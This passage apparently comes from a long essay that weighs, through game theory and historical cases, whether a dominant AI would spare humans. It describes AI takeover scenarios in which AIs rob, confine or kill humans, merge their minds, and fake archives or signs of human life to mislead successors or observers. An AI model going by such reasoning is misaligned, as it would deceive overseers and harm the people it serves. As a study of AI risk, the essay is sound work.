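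The norm Chakrabarti describes protects creators, so humans fit more naturally into the chain. Humans made the dominant AI, and it may make its successor, so "spare whoever made you" covers both without mentioning what kind of agent they are. But an AI might read the phrase narrowly, decide that its creators were the few hundred people who trained it, and leave everyone else unprotected. The rule also would not protect an AI from a conqueror it did not create.

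### If everyone knows which AI will be last

If everyone knows that the tenth AI will never have a successor, the tenth has nothing to fear and robs the ninth. The ninth can see this coming and gains nothing by sparing the eighth, so it robs the eighth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, back to the dominant AI, which robs humans. A known last generation therefore defeats a norm against robbing predecessors, whether or not the norm includes humans.

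The unravelling doesn't require the last AI to be completely safe. Suppose an AI without a successor keeps whatever it took, so robbing its predecessor brings it 70. If a successor will arrive with probability *s* and will punish robbery, the AI gets 70 − 40*s* on average from robbing and 50 from sparing, so it should spare its predecessor only if *s* is above one half. One later AI that everyone expects to be secure is therefore enough to start the unravelling.

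Sparing can still be an equilibrium when players don't know who will be last, as in the experiment, where each new player had a 90 percent chance of having a successor. So the limit on AI design that Filan thought possible would undermine sparing the most if AIs could predict when they would reach it. A dominant AI may also have good reason to think it is the last, since it has no rivals and can use everything it controls to prevent another AI from overpowering it.

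### When successors have short memories

The milder rule requires AIs to remember a long history. To tell whether a robbery was a crime or a punishment, an AI has to know what the victim did, then what the victim's victim did, and so on. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, showed that even mild limits on what players know about the past can stop the young from supporting the old.

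Suppose each AI sees only what the last three AIs did. The tenth AI knows about the seventh, eighth and ninth. The eleventh will know about the eighth, ninth and tenth when it judges the tenth. What the seventh did therefore can't affect how the eleventh treats the tenth, so the tenth has no reason to take it into account. For the same reason, every AI ignores the oldest act it can see, which in effect shortens their memories to two acts. The argument then repeats until no AI responds to anything its predecessors did, and all of them rob.

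An AI that was exactly indifferent between sparing and robbing could still base its choice on the past without losing anything. Bhaskar found equilibria of this kind, in which players choose partly at random, but they disappear if each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the others can't see. Bhaskar's earlier paper, *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded* (1994), suggests that money might make up for short memories. *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon 2001) also finds that cooperation fails in some classes of games if newcomers can see only recent history.

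*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) extends the result to a wide class of games in which only one player moves at a time. The result doesn't hold when several players move at once, because they can then reinforce each other's responses to the past. Short memories are therefore a more serious problem for a chain of dominant AIs, each deciding alone, than for a society of near-equals who act at the same time.

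AIs could presumably keep complete records, but a successor would have to believe them. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that even if players can tell their successors about the past, there is an equilibrium in which nobody does. They also suspect that the retiring owner of a firm would report whichever history raised the firm's price. A dominant AI that controlled every archive could similarly claim that humans had attacked first, or that they had died out naturally.

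Living humans would be harder to fake. If a successor found them alive, it would know that no earlier AI had wiped them out, even if it knew nothing else about those AIs.

Crude evidence like this can sometimes sustain cooperation better than a detailed record of the recent past. In another example from Bhaskar and colleagues, each player sees only how many of the last two players cooperated. Everyone cooperates if both did and refuses otherwise. A player who sees that only one cooperated, and thinks the most recent player refused, knows that its successor will refuse regardless, so it refuses too. This makes the threat to refuse credible. Human extinction would be similarly crude evidence, because a later AI might know that someone had killed the humans without knowing who.

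### What students did in the pension game

Offerman and colleagues had 77 students at Tilburg University play the game in sequences of up to a dozen players. The students also wrote down what they would do after any history of play. They could see every earlier choice, so short memories were not a problem.

Without advice, students cooperated in 5 of 31 choices, and 28 of the 39 wrote that they would never cooperate. Another group read a recommendation to follow the grim trigger, with an explanation of why it was in everyone's interest. They cooperated in 11 of 30 choices. Just over half of this group wrote a strategy that rewarded cooperation in some way, but 16 of 38 wrote that they would never cooperate.

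The advice looks worse over a long sequence. Offerman and colleagues placed the written strategies in random order a million times and calculated the results. Without advice, about 18 percent of players cooperated throughout. With advice, 37 percent cooperated at first, but the rate soon fell to 7 percent because students who followed the grim trigger stopped cooperating as soon as anyone refused. Some students seemed uncomfortable with this, as five who had written down the recommended strategy cooperated in the actual game when the strategy required them to refuse.

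Chakrabarti's letter is a similar recommendation, since he hopes it will enter the data that developers use to train AIs. The experiment gives some reason to think that such advice can make players consider their successors. But a dominant AI would also have to consider how many AIs later in the chain would ignore the advice. The students in the experiment did not have to decide whether a different kind of player was part of the sequence.

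### When sparing humans would pay

The pension game uses fixed payoffs, but the cost of sparing humans could be very small or very large. As an illustration, let 1 be the value to the dominant AI of controlling everything it could ever reach. Let *q* be the chance that a successor with other goals displaces it, Δ the amount by which sparing humans raises the chance that this successor will spare it, and *v* the value of being spared. If sparing humans costs *c*, it pays when

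*q* × Δ × *v* > *c*.

With *q* = 0.2, Δ = 0.05 and *v* = 0.1, the left side is 0.001. The AI should give up as much as a thousandth of its resources to spare humans, but no more. The table shows how this limit changes with other invented numbers.

| Chance of displacement | Increase in the chance that the successor spares it | Value of being spared | Most that it should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 10% | 0.1% |
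| 20% | 50 points | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50 points | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 5 points | 10% | 0.005% |

Chakrabarti thinks that keeping Earth habitable would probably take only a tiny share of an advanced AI's resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest of the solar system might lose far less than a thousandth of its resources by leaving the planet alone. An AI still confined to Earth would give up much more.

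The condition is unlikely to protect human property on a large scale. If humans owned half of everything, a dominant AI that spared all of it would give up far more than even the highest limit in the table. It could instead keep humans alive on a small reserve and take the rest, expecting its successor to do the same for it. The argument therefore supports a norm against killing the weak more strongly than one against robbing them.

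Humans might also be dangerous to keep. They built one powerful AI and could try to build another, which would raise *q*, the chance of displacement. The dominant AI loses at least 0.9 in this example if it is displaced, even if its successor spares it. Raising *q* by about a tenth of a percentage point would therefore cancel the whole benefit in the first row. The AI could reduce this danger by watching humans closely and keeping them away from computers, but humans would then lose much more than their property.

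The most uncertain number is Δ. It combines the chance that the successor considers the treatment of humans relevant with the chance that it acts on this. If these are 25 and 20 percent, and the successor would otherwise never spare a predecessor, Δ is 5 percentage points. It would be zero if all successors followed a rule that covered only AIs, and could be negative if they took restraint as a sign of weakness.

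Δ could be much larger if the successor cared about humans. Chakrabarti raises the possibility that another group of people has already built an AI that shares human values and is hiding from the dominant one. Such an AI could hold the killing of humans against the dominant AI without relying on any theory of precedent.

### Successors that share the AI's goals

A dominant AI would prefer that any successor share its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AIs will generally try to preserve their goals, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. A paperclip maximiser that designs its own replacement therefore has reason to give it the same goal.

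If a dominant AI succeeds in giving its successor the same goals, it doesn't need the successor's mercy. An AI that wants only paperclips, for example, can let its successor dismantle it and turn the parts into paperclips, because it valued its own survival only as a way to make more of them. In the break-even condition, *q* counts only successors with other goals, so it falls towards zero. An AI that cared more about its own existence could design its successor to preserve it, instead of relying on the example it had set in its treatment of humans.

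A group of AIs could do the same by building a joint successor or, as *If Anyone Builds It* also suggests, by directly fusing their minds. The new agent would keep each member's goals. Humans could lose everything in the process, and their loss would give no member reason to worry about how the new agent would treat it.

But an AI may be unable to pass on its goals reliably. Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI building a more capable version of itself faces the same danger humans face in building AI, because the new version might have different goals and destroy the original. Assadi's point that neural networks are opaque even to themselves supports this worry.

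Salib's argument implies that such successors would be more dangerous but also less likely. A dominant AI would have nothing to fear from successors it could control, and good reason not to build any it knew it couldn't. Developers today build AIs they don't fully understand partly because they fear competitors will get ahead. A dominant AI has no competitors and could spend a century checking a new design. So the argument from successors works only if the AI makes a mistake or its goals change without its noticing.

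Distance could produce such changes. Chakrabarti notes that the speed of light limits an AI's control over its distant sub-agents, which might develop other goals or a distorted version of the original ones. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star system. An AI that expanded across the galaxy would have to leave parts of itself unsupervised for thousands of years, and some might become strong enough to threaten it.

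The best reply to the objection from shared goals is that sub-agents that began as copies would probably interpret precedents much as the original did, and all of them would know what it had done to humans. If many became powerful at once, they would form a society of near-equals and again have reason to care how each of them treated the weak. But their common origin also gives them an obvious place to draw a boundary. They could agree to spare everyone descended from the original and still see humans as outsiders.

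The AI could also prevent the problem by not expanding, or by sending out machines too simple to rebel. Chakrabarti accepts that his argument draws on human conditions, such as short lives, short distances and similar minds, and says it probably won't apply to AIs without significant changes.

### Aliens and simulators

Some writers extend the argument beyond the AI's successors. Chakrabarti suggests that a dominant AI might one day meet powerful aliens who would trust it more if it had treated humans well. The aliens might know from old radio signals that another civilisation had lived on Earth. The AI might also be in a computer simulation run as a test, which it might fail by destroying the simulated humans.

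Goal preservation doesn't address either possibility, because neither requires the AI to create or tolerate a successor. The break-even condition still applies, with *q* as the chance of meeting such observers. Since sparing humans could take very few of the AI's resources, even a small chance might be enough to make it worthwhile.

But the AI would know almost nothing about what these observers wanted. Aliens whose own AIs had killed their makers might see nothing wrong with this AI doing the same, and simulators might be looking for ruthless agents. Without evidence about which observers are more likely, the AI can't tell whether Δ is positive or negative. Faking signs of human life might also take fewer resources than keeping humans alive, at least if the aliens stayed far away.

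Some versions do not require a meeting because they rely on acausal coordination, in which agents who can't affect each other reason alike and so choose alike. An AI might spare humans because it thought that similar AIs elsewhere would then spare the weak too, and that it would benefit from being an agent whose choice was matched in this way. Assadi mentions the idea only to say that its significance seems quite unclear.

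### Will one AI pull ahead?

All this matters only if one AI becomes dominant. Assadi's estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software explosion comes from an essay he last edited in January 2026, so it doesn't reflect anything since then. It also rests on weak data. The most reliable of the estimates he considers comes from programmers' changes to the chess engine Stockfish, and it gives the lowest value for *r*, the measure of returns to research in Davidson and Eth's model. Research on soybean yields typically gives a value below 1, which would mean no explosion, while estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5.

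If AIs take over more of the work of AI research, the feedback loop in that model becomes more complete. But that alone wouldn't show whether *r* is above 1 when the supply of chips is fixed. Assadi also expects AIs to run short of data in such an explosion, because AIs confined to a room could learn more about chess but not about geography. The most useful new evidence would come from developers who improved their models without adding computing power.

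A fast software explosion could turn a small lead into dominance. Suppose one developer is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If software efficiency doubles every 13 weeks, its AI is twice as efficient as the rival's. If efficiency doubles every week, the same lead makes its AI about 8,000 times as efficient (2¹³), provided progress continues at that rate and the rival can't copy the leader's advances. But two developers that started almost together might both go through a software explosion without either becoming dominant.

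One AI could also become dominant without any explosion. It might own far more chips than its rivals, win a war against them or form through a merger, so the chance of dominance could be higher than the 5 to 10 percent estimate. The terms of a merger would matter a great deal to humans. AIs that still needed human allies could insist on a rule protecting humans before they gave up their separate power, but none of them would be left to enforce it after the merger.

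## Historical exclusions that spread and ones that did not

Nobody has seen AIs exclude anyone from a protection norm, but human societies have often withdrawn protection or rights from some of their members. If one exclusion makes others more likely, people who were safe at first should sometimes lose protection later, partly because of the first exclusion. The causal link is harder to check than the order of events, because a government that persecutes two groups may have meant to persecute both from the start.

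### Niemöller and Nazi Germany

Assadi expects AIs to reason like the speaker in Martin Niemöller's poem, who stays silent while the Nazis come for one group after another. Niemöller was a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and, in Assadi's account, had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi thinks Niemöller learned that people protect themselves by respecting the rights of others. The regime imprisoned him from 1937 until 1945.

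But the boundary may not have moved. Niemöller seems to have assumed that baptised Christians did not count as Jews, whereas the Nazis classified people by ancestry. If so, the rule had covered his parishioners of Jewish descent from the start. Like any precedent, the early persecution fitted more than one rule, and he had inferred the wrong one. An old AI could make the same mistake if it voted for "protect only AIs" and the others meant "protect only AIs that still work".

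The Nazis also attacked people on the protected side of their racial line, so ancestry did not limit the persecution. They began mass arrests of communists in early 1933 and began killing disabled Germans in 1939. But the arrests of communists came before the regime's first laws against Jews, which suggests that the Nazis had several enemies from the beginning, rather than moving from one to the next because the first persecution had succeeded.

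Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, which he thinks does not fit the usual concern about AI. If he is right, the Nazis' choice of later victims is also a poor guide to what self-interested AIs would do. The case raises another difficulty for him, because German Jews had held citizenship and property under the same law as their neighbours, and sharing a legal system did not save them.

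### How Louisiana removed its voters

Between 1890 and 1908, all eleven former Confederate states adopted rules to keep Black men from voting. Mississippi was first, adopting literacy tests and poll taxes in 1890. By 1892 it had only about nine thousand registered Black voters, according to EBSCO's *Mississippi Constitution Disfranchises Black Voters*. Black men who lost the vote kept their legal protection against robbery and murder, but they had less power to defend their other rights.

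The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Louisiana could not ban Black voters outright, so it made voting harder in ways that also affected many white men.

| Date | Registered white voters | Registered Black voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 126,884 | 127,923 |
| 1897 | 164,088 | 130,344 |
| January 1898 | 74,133 | 12,902 |
| 1900 | about 124,000 | 5,320 |

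Between 1897 and 1898, registration in Louisiana fell by 90 percent among Black voters and by 55 percent among white voters. The figures for those years come from 64 Parishes, a website on Louisiana's history, and those for 1888 come from *The Louisiana Story*, an account of voting in the state.

Most of the fall in the number of Black voters in Louisiana came from new registration laws that preceded the state's 1898 constitution, though the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, attributes the loss to the constitution. According to 64 Parishes, Louisiana held its referendum on calling a constitutional convention only after these laws had shrunk the electorate, so men who had dropped off the rolls could not vote against the convention. This is one of the mechanisms Volokh describes, in which an early decision changes who has power over later ones.

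Writers disagree about whether Louisiana's leaders wanted to remove white voters too. *James Lee Dickey*, a study of a Black leader in Texas, describes Southern governments that wanted property holders to rule and deliberately shut out poor white people. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century* calls the loss of white voters unintended and says the state quickly corrected it. Louisiana's Democratic leaders did have a motive for removing some white voters, because Republicans, whose core supporters were Black, and the mostly white Populists had together done unusually well in the 1896 election for governor. In 1900, the Democratic candidate won 78 percent of the vote.

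The "grandfather clause" in Louisiana's new constitution let many white men vote without meeting the education and property requirements. It exempted men who had the right to vote at the start of 1867, before Black men could vote there, as well as their sons and grandsons and some immigrants. According to the text on the website History Matters, these men had to register before September 1, 1898, after which nobody else could use the exemption.

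*The Louisiana Story* puts the Black share of voters at 4.1 percent within two years of the new constitution. *James Lee Dickey* gives 5,320 Black voters for 1900. If both figures describe the same rolls, there were probably about 124,000 white voters, which would mean white registration had recovered to about three quarters of its 1897 level. Black registration fell further, to about 1,000 by 1904.

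Louisiana later used a more selective test, which required applicants for voter registration to explain a passage of the state or federal constitution. In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), a federal court noted that the local registrar chose the passage and decided whether the explanation was good enough. Applicants could be given anything from a sentence about freedom of worship to a list of technical court orders. The court struck the test down as a scheme to stop Black people from voting. In *Suppressing Black Votes*, Keele, Cubbison and White (2021) found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that used the test, while white registration hardly changed.

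White people lost the vote mainly when the law could not name the people it was aimed at. AIs that were free to rewrite the law could exclude "humans" by name. But if a rule barred them from distinguishing between humans and AIs, they would need a substitute such as "anyone who does not work", which would also endanger obsolete AIs. This somewhat supports Hanson's advice to have as few formal differences as possible. However, officials with enough discretion can get round such a rule without harming their own side, as they did with the test on the constitution.

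Louisiana is weaker evidence that seeing one exclusion succeed leads people to attempt another. White and Black voters dropped off the rolls in the same year under the same laws, so the white losses were not a response to the successful exclusion of Black voters.

### Do coups lead to more coups?

A coup breaks the rule against taking power by force, and its victim is a ruler rather than a weak minority, so it more closely resembles the chain of dominant AIs, in which each may suffer what it did to the one before. But there have been enough coups to study statistically, and researchers have asked whether one makes the next more likely.

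*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982, allowing for the possibility that poverty and coups cause each other. It found that a coup made further coups more likely, but found little evidence that coups slowed income growth. The finding on income growth does not support Assadi's view that insecurity harms everyone, although later studies have found that coups reduce growth and investment.

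Collier and Hoeffler (2005), in *Coup Traps*, suggest that coups might repeat because a government that took power in one has to claim that this was legitimate, which makes it harder to condemn anyone who tries the same thing. They tested the idea on African records of 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that went no further. When twice as much time had passed since the last plot, the risk of another was 62.7 percent lower. For a country with the average risk, that would be a drop from 10.4 percent a year to about 4 percent. Collier and Hoeffler warn that some governments may have invented plots as an excuse to remove their enemies.

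Coups could also cluster in some countries without one causing another. Suppose that half of all countries have a 20 percent chance of a coup every year, the other half have a 2 percent chance, and nobody learns anything from past coups. A country that has just had a coup is probably one of the risky ones, so its chance of another next year is about 18 percent on average. After a year without a coup, the average chance is about 10 percent. This difference appears even though past coups don't change any country's risk. Meyersson, who studies the effects of coups on development, points out that researchers cannot observe this underlying risk.

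Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) later tried to separate the two explanations in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, with 465 coups, about half of them successful. They ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of possible causes to see which results survived. Having had at least one earlier coup reliably predicted another when the analysis allowed for differences between regions, but this result no longer passed their test when it allowed for all lasting differences between individual countries.

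That is only modest evidence against a coup trap. A country can have its first coup only once, so comparing each country with itself over time gives the test little data. The time since the last coup still generally helped predict the next one. Gassebner and colleagues stress that the correlations they found may not be causal.

A weak AI deciding whether to help exclude humans would face the same uncertainty, because the risk of a later attack is a reason to vote against exclusion only if voting for it would increase that risk.

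Gassebner and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Miller and others, which found that coups do not spread to other countries. Potential plotters apparently do not see a coup in a neighboring country as a precedent.

### American slavery

Slavery in what became the United States lasted from the seventeenth century until 1865. It excluded people by race, combined with descent from an enslaved mother. For most of that time, white citizens' property stayed largely secure under the same courts that enforced ownership of people. The exclusion came closest to spreading when it endangered free Black people. They were legally free, but because they shared the visible marker of race, kidnappers could seize them and sell them as slaves.

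Abraham Lincoln warned white Americans that slavery might one day threaten them. In a private note from the 1850s, he argued that a man who justifies enslaving others because his skin is lighter should, by that rule, become the slave of the first person he meets with lighter skin still. If the man appeals to superior intellect, he should become the slave of the first person he meets who is more intelligent. Assadi's A AIs are in much the same position as this man. White Americans, however, did not go on to enslave one another by shade or intellect. Lincoln had found an inconsistency in the case for slavery, but most people who benefited from slavery did not feel endangered.

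Slaveholders also needed the labour of the people they enslaved, which was both the reason for enslaving them and a reason to keep them alive. If AIs did not need human labour, they would have no motive to enslave humans, but also one less reason to keep them alive.

Slavery has sometimes led to the deaths of free people. Assadi's examples are the Third Servile War, in which rebel slaves crucified Roman citizens, and Haiti in 1804, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French. In the United States, slavery ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. But the excluded people were the attackers in Rome and Haiti, and in the United States many enslaved and formerly enslaved people fought for the Union. In the case of the twelve AIs, the humans could not fight back, so the only danger to the AIs would come from each other.

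### What other nations learned from Cherokee removal

Native Americans also lost their land while white citizens' titles stayed secure. Assadi argues that the United States would have done better to take less. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native peoples to take up modern farming, which might have needed only a tenth of their land. The government would press them to give up most of the rest in exchange for ploughs and training, and would recognise their borders around what remained. The Cherokees in Georgia adopted modern farming and a government much like the American one.

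White settlers moved onto Cherokee land, and the government did not have enough police to stop them. Under Andrew Jackson, it broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other nations and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi attributes this to Jackson's racism as well as the lack of policing. He thinks breaking the treaties and removing these nations harmed even the United States' own interests, because nations further west no longer trusted American promises and fought harder, which made later wars more costly.

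This is plausible, though Assadi says he is not an expert on the period, and he does not compare the cost of those wars with the value of the land. Other Native nations drew the lesson because they were on the same side of the boundary as the Cherokees and could expect the same treatment. The example doesn't show that white citizens had reason to fear for their own farms. If AIs broke their promises to one group of humans, other humans might likewise stop trusting them, but a weak AI might see no danger to itself.

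The other nations' distrust mattered because they could still fight, so the United States had to pay for further wars. It won those wars and took the land. A group of humans with no means of resistance could not impose even the cost of a war.

The Cherokees had also adopted many of their neighbours' institutions, and it did not save them. But they remained a separate people on separate land, so their case is weaker evidence about humans and AIs who own companies together. Even the policy that Assadi prefers would have taken most of their land. He told Filan on AXRP that he thought Jefferson's plan was economically rational, but he did not claim it was just.

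Filan took removal as a sign that property rights are hard to repair once someone has broken them. Assadi thinks the federal government should have policed the settlers, as he hopes AIs would police one another. Filan pointed out that the country could hardly have policed its own president. AIs would have a similar problem if those most eager to rob humans were also in charge of enforcing the law.

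### Tasmania and other conquests

Assadi thinks total seizure after a conquest is rare. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands under British rule and lost them only in 1948. He also cites Yelü Chucai, an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax the people of conquered China instead of killing them to make room for pasture.

In these cases the conquered people were useful to their conquerors. Keeping familiar rulers made a country easier to govern, and people had to be alive and working to pay taxes. Filan objected that the Romans often enslaved the people they conquered, and Assadi replied that even the Romans did not enslave everyone in Gaul or take most of its land. But humans who had stopped working would produce nothing to tax, so AIs could tax only what those humans owned, which might amount to seizing it slowly.

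Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to the one that people worried about AI have in mind. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. By the time Europeans arrived around 1800, Tasmanians had only poor canoes and may have lost the ability to fish. Some anthropologists think they could no longer light new fires, but others dispute this. They lived in family bands with no central authority that could sign a treaty. Colonists killed many of them in scattered fighting, then moved the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Some people today descend from Tasmanian women and European seal hunters.

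The marker was obvious and the loss was nearly total, but nothing in Assadi's account suggests that settlers then began to seize each other's farms. He gives two reasons why AIs might behave differently. The gap in ability between the two peoples was enormous, and they had never lived under the same system of property. Filan suggested that the gap between AIs and humans would eventually be just as large, so Assadi's argument has to rest mostly on the second difference. That requires AIs and humans to have shared one system for a long time before the gap becomes so wide.

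### Why War Communism is weak evidence

Under War Communism, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took food from peasants and banned private trade. On AXRP, Assadi said industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their population. Lenin then abandoned the policy.

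Russia was also suffering from the First World War and a civil war, as Assadi acknowledges, so property policy cannot explain the whole collapse. A more basic difficulty is that the Bolsheviks wanted to abolish private property in industry, and eventually money, rather than withdraw property rights from one group while guaranteeing everyone else's. A peasant whose grain they had taken did not need to infer from a factory owner's fate that his own property was at risk.

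War Communism therefore supports the claim that a complex economy needs secure property, which Yudkowsky and Soares need not deny. It doesn't show that AIs would work or invest less if the law took everything from humans but still protected AIs. In the simple model, the lost output *d* could be huge if every AI feared robbery and close to zero if none did. A better test would be a society that robbed one clearly marked group while keeping its promises to everyone else. American slavery is closer to that test, and the wider economy did not collapse as Russia's did.

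### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases in which a society excluded a particular group.

| Who lost protection or rights | Marker | When | What happened to people on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in Nazi Germany | Ancestry | 1933–1945 | The regime also killed or imprisoned disabled people and political opponents |
| Black voters in Louisiana | Race, through tests and other requirements | 1890s–1960s | Over half of white registrations disappeared, and white numbers then partly recovered |
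| Enslaved people in the United States | Race and descent | 1600s–1865 | White citizens' property stayed largely secure until the Civil War |
| Cherokees | Membership of a Native nation | From the 1830s | White citizens kept their land |
| Tasmanians | Indigenous descent | From about 1800 | Settlers apparently stayed secure |

When a clear marker separated the excluded group from everyone else, people outside that group were often safe, but Nazi Germany had such a marker and still attacked some of them. A marker seems to have worked best where it could be written openly into law. In Louisiana, race was an equally obvious marker, but the state's leaders could not write it into law. The substitute they used removed far more white voters than a later test that let officials choose whom to fail.

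White Populists in Louisiana may also have lost allies against the Democrats when Black men lost the vote. This fits balance-of-power models, in which excluding one party can leave another without enough support. This loss is the closest historical parallel to the danger facing a weak AI, but it depended on Black men having had votes that counted.

Outside powers ended the long exclusions, not fear among the people they protected of being excluded next. The Union army ended American slavery, foreign armies defeated the Nazis, and federal courts and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 overcame Southern disfranchisement. AIs that commanded nearly all the world's force would face no comparable outside power.

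These cases are not a fair sample, because people on each side of the dispute chose many of them to make a point. The cases that would most support Assadi are also hard to find in the historical record, because when people refuse to rob a minority for fear of being next, there is no robbery to record. The exclusions that did happen may mostly be ones where the people who gained already felt safe, so the failure of most to spread is only limited evidence against his argument.

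Human feelings further complicate the comparison. Hatred drove some of these exclusions, and sympathy led many people to oppose slavery or hide Jews from the Nazis, but AIs might not share either feeling. Most of the victims could also fight, flee or work, whereas humans might be far weaker compared with advanced AIs. The gap in ability was widest in Tasmania, but Aboriginal Tasmanians had never shared a legal system with the settlers. German Jews and Black Louisianans had shared one with those who excluded them, but there was no such gap in ability. Assadi expects humans to keep their property where a long-shared legal system is combined with a gap as wide as Tasmania's, and none of these cases has both.
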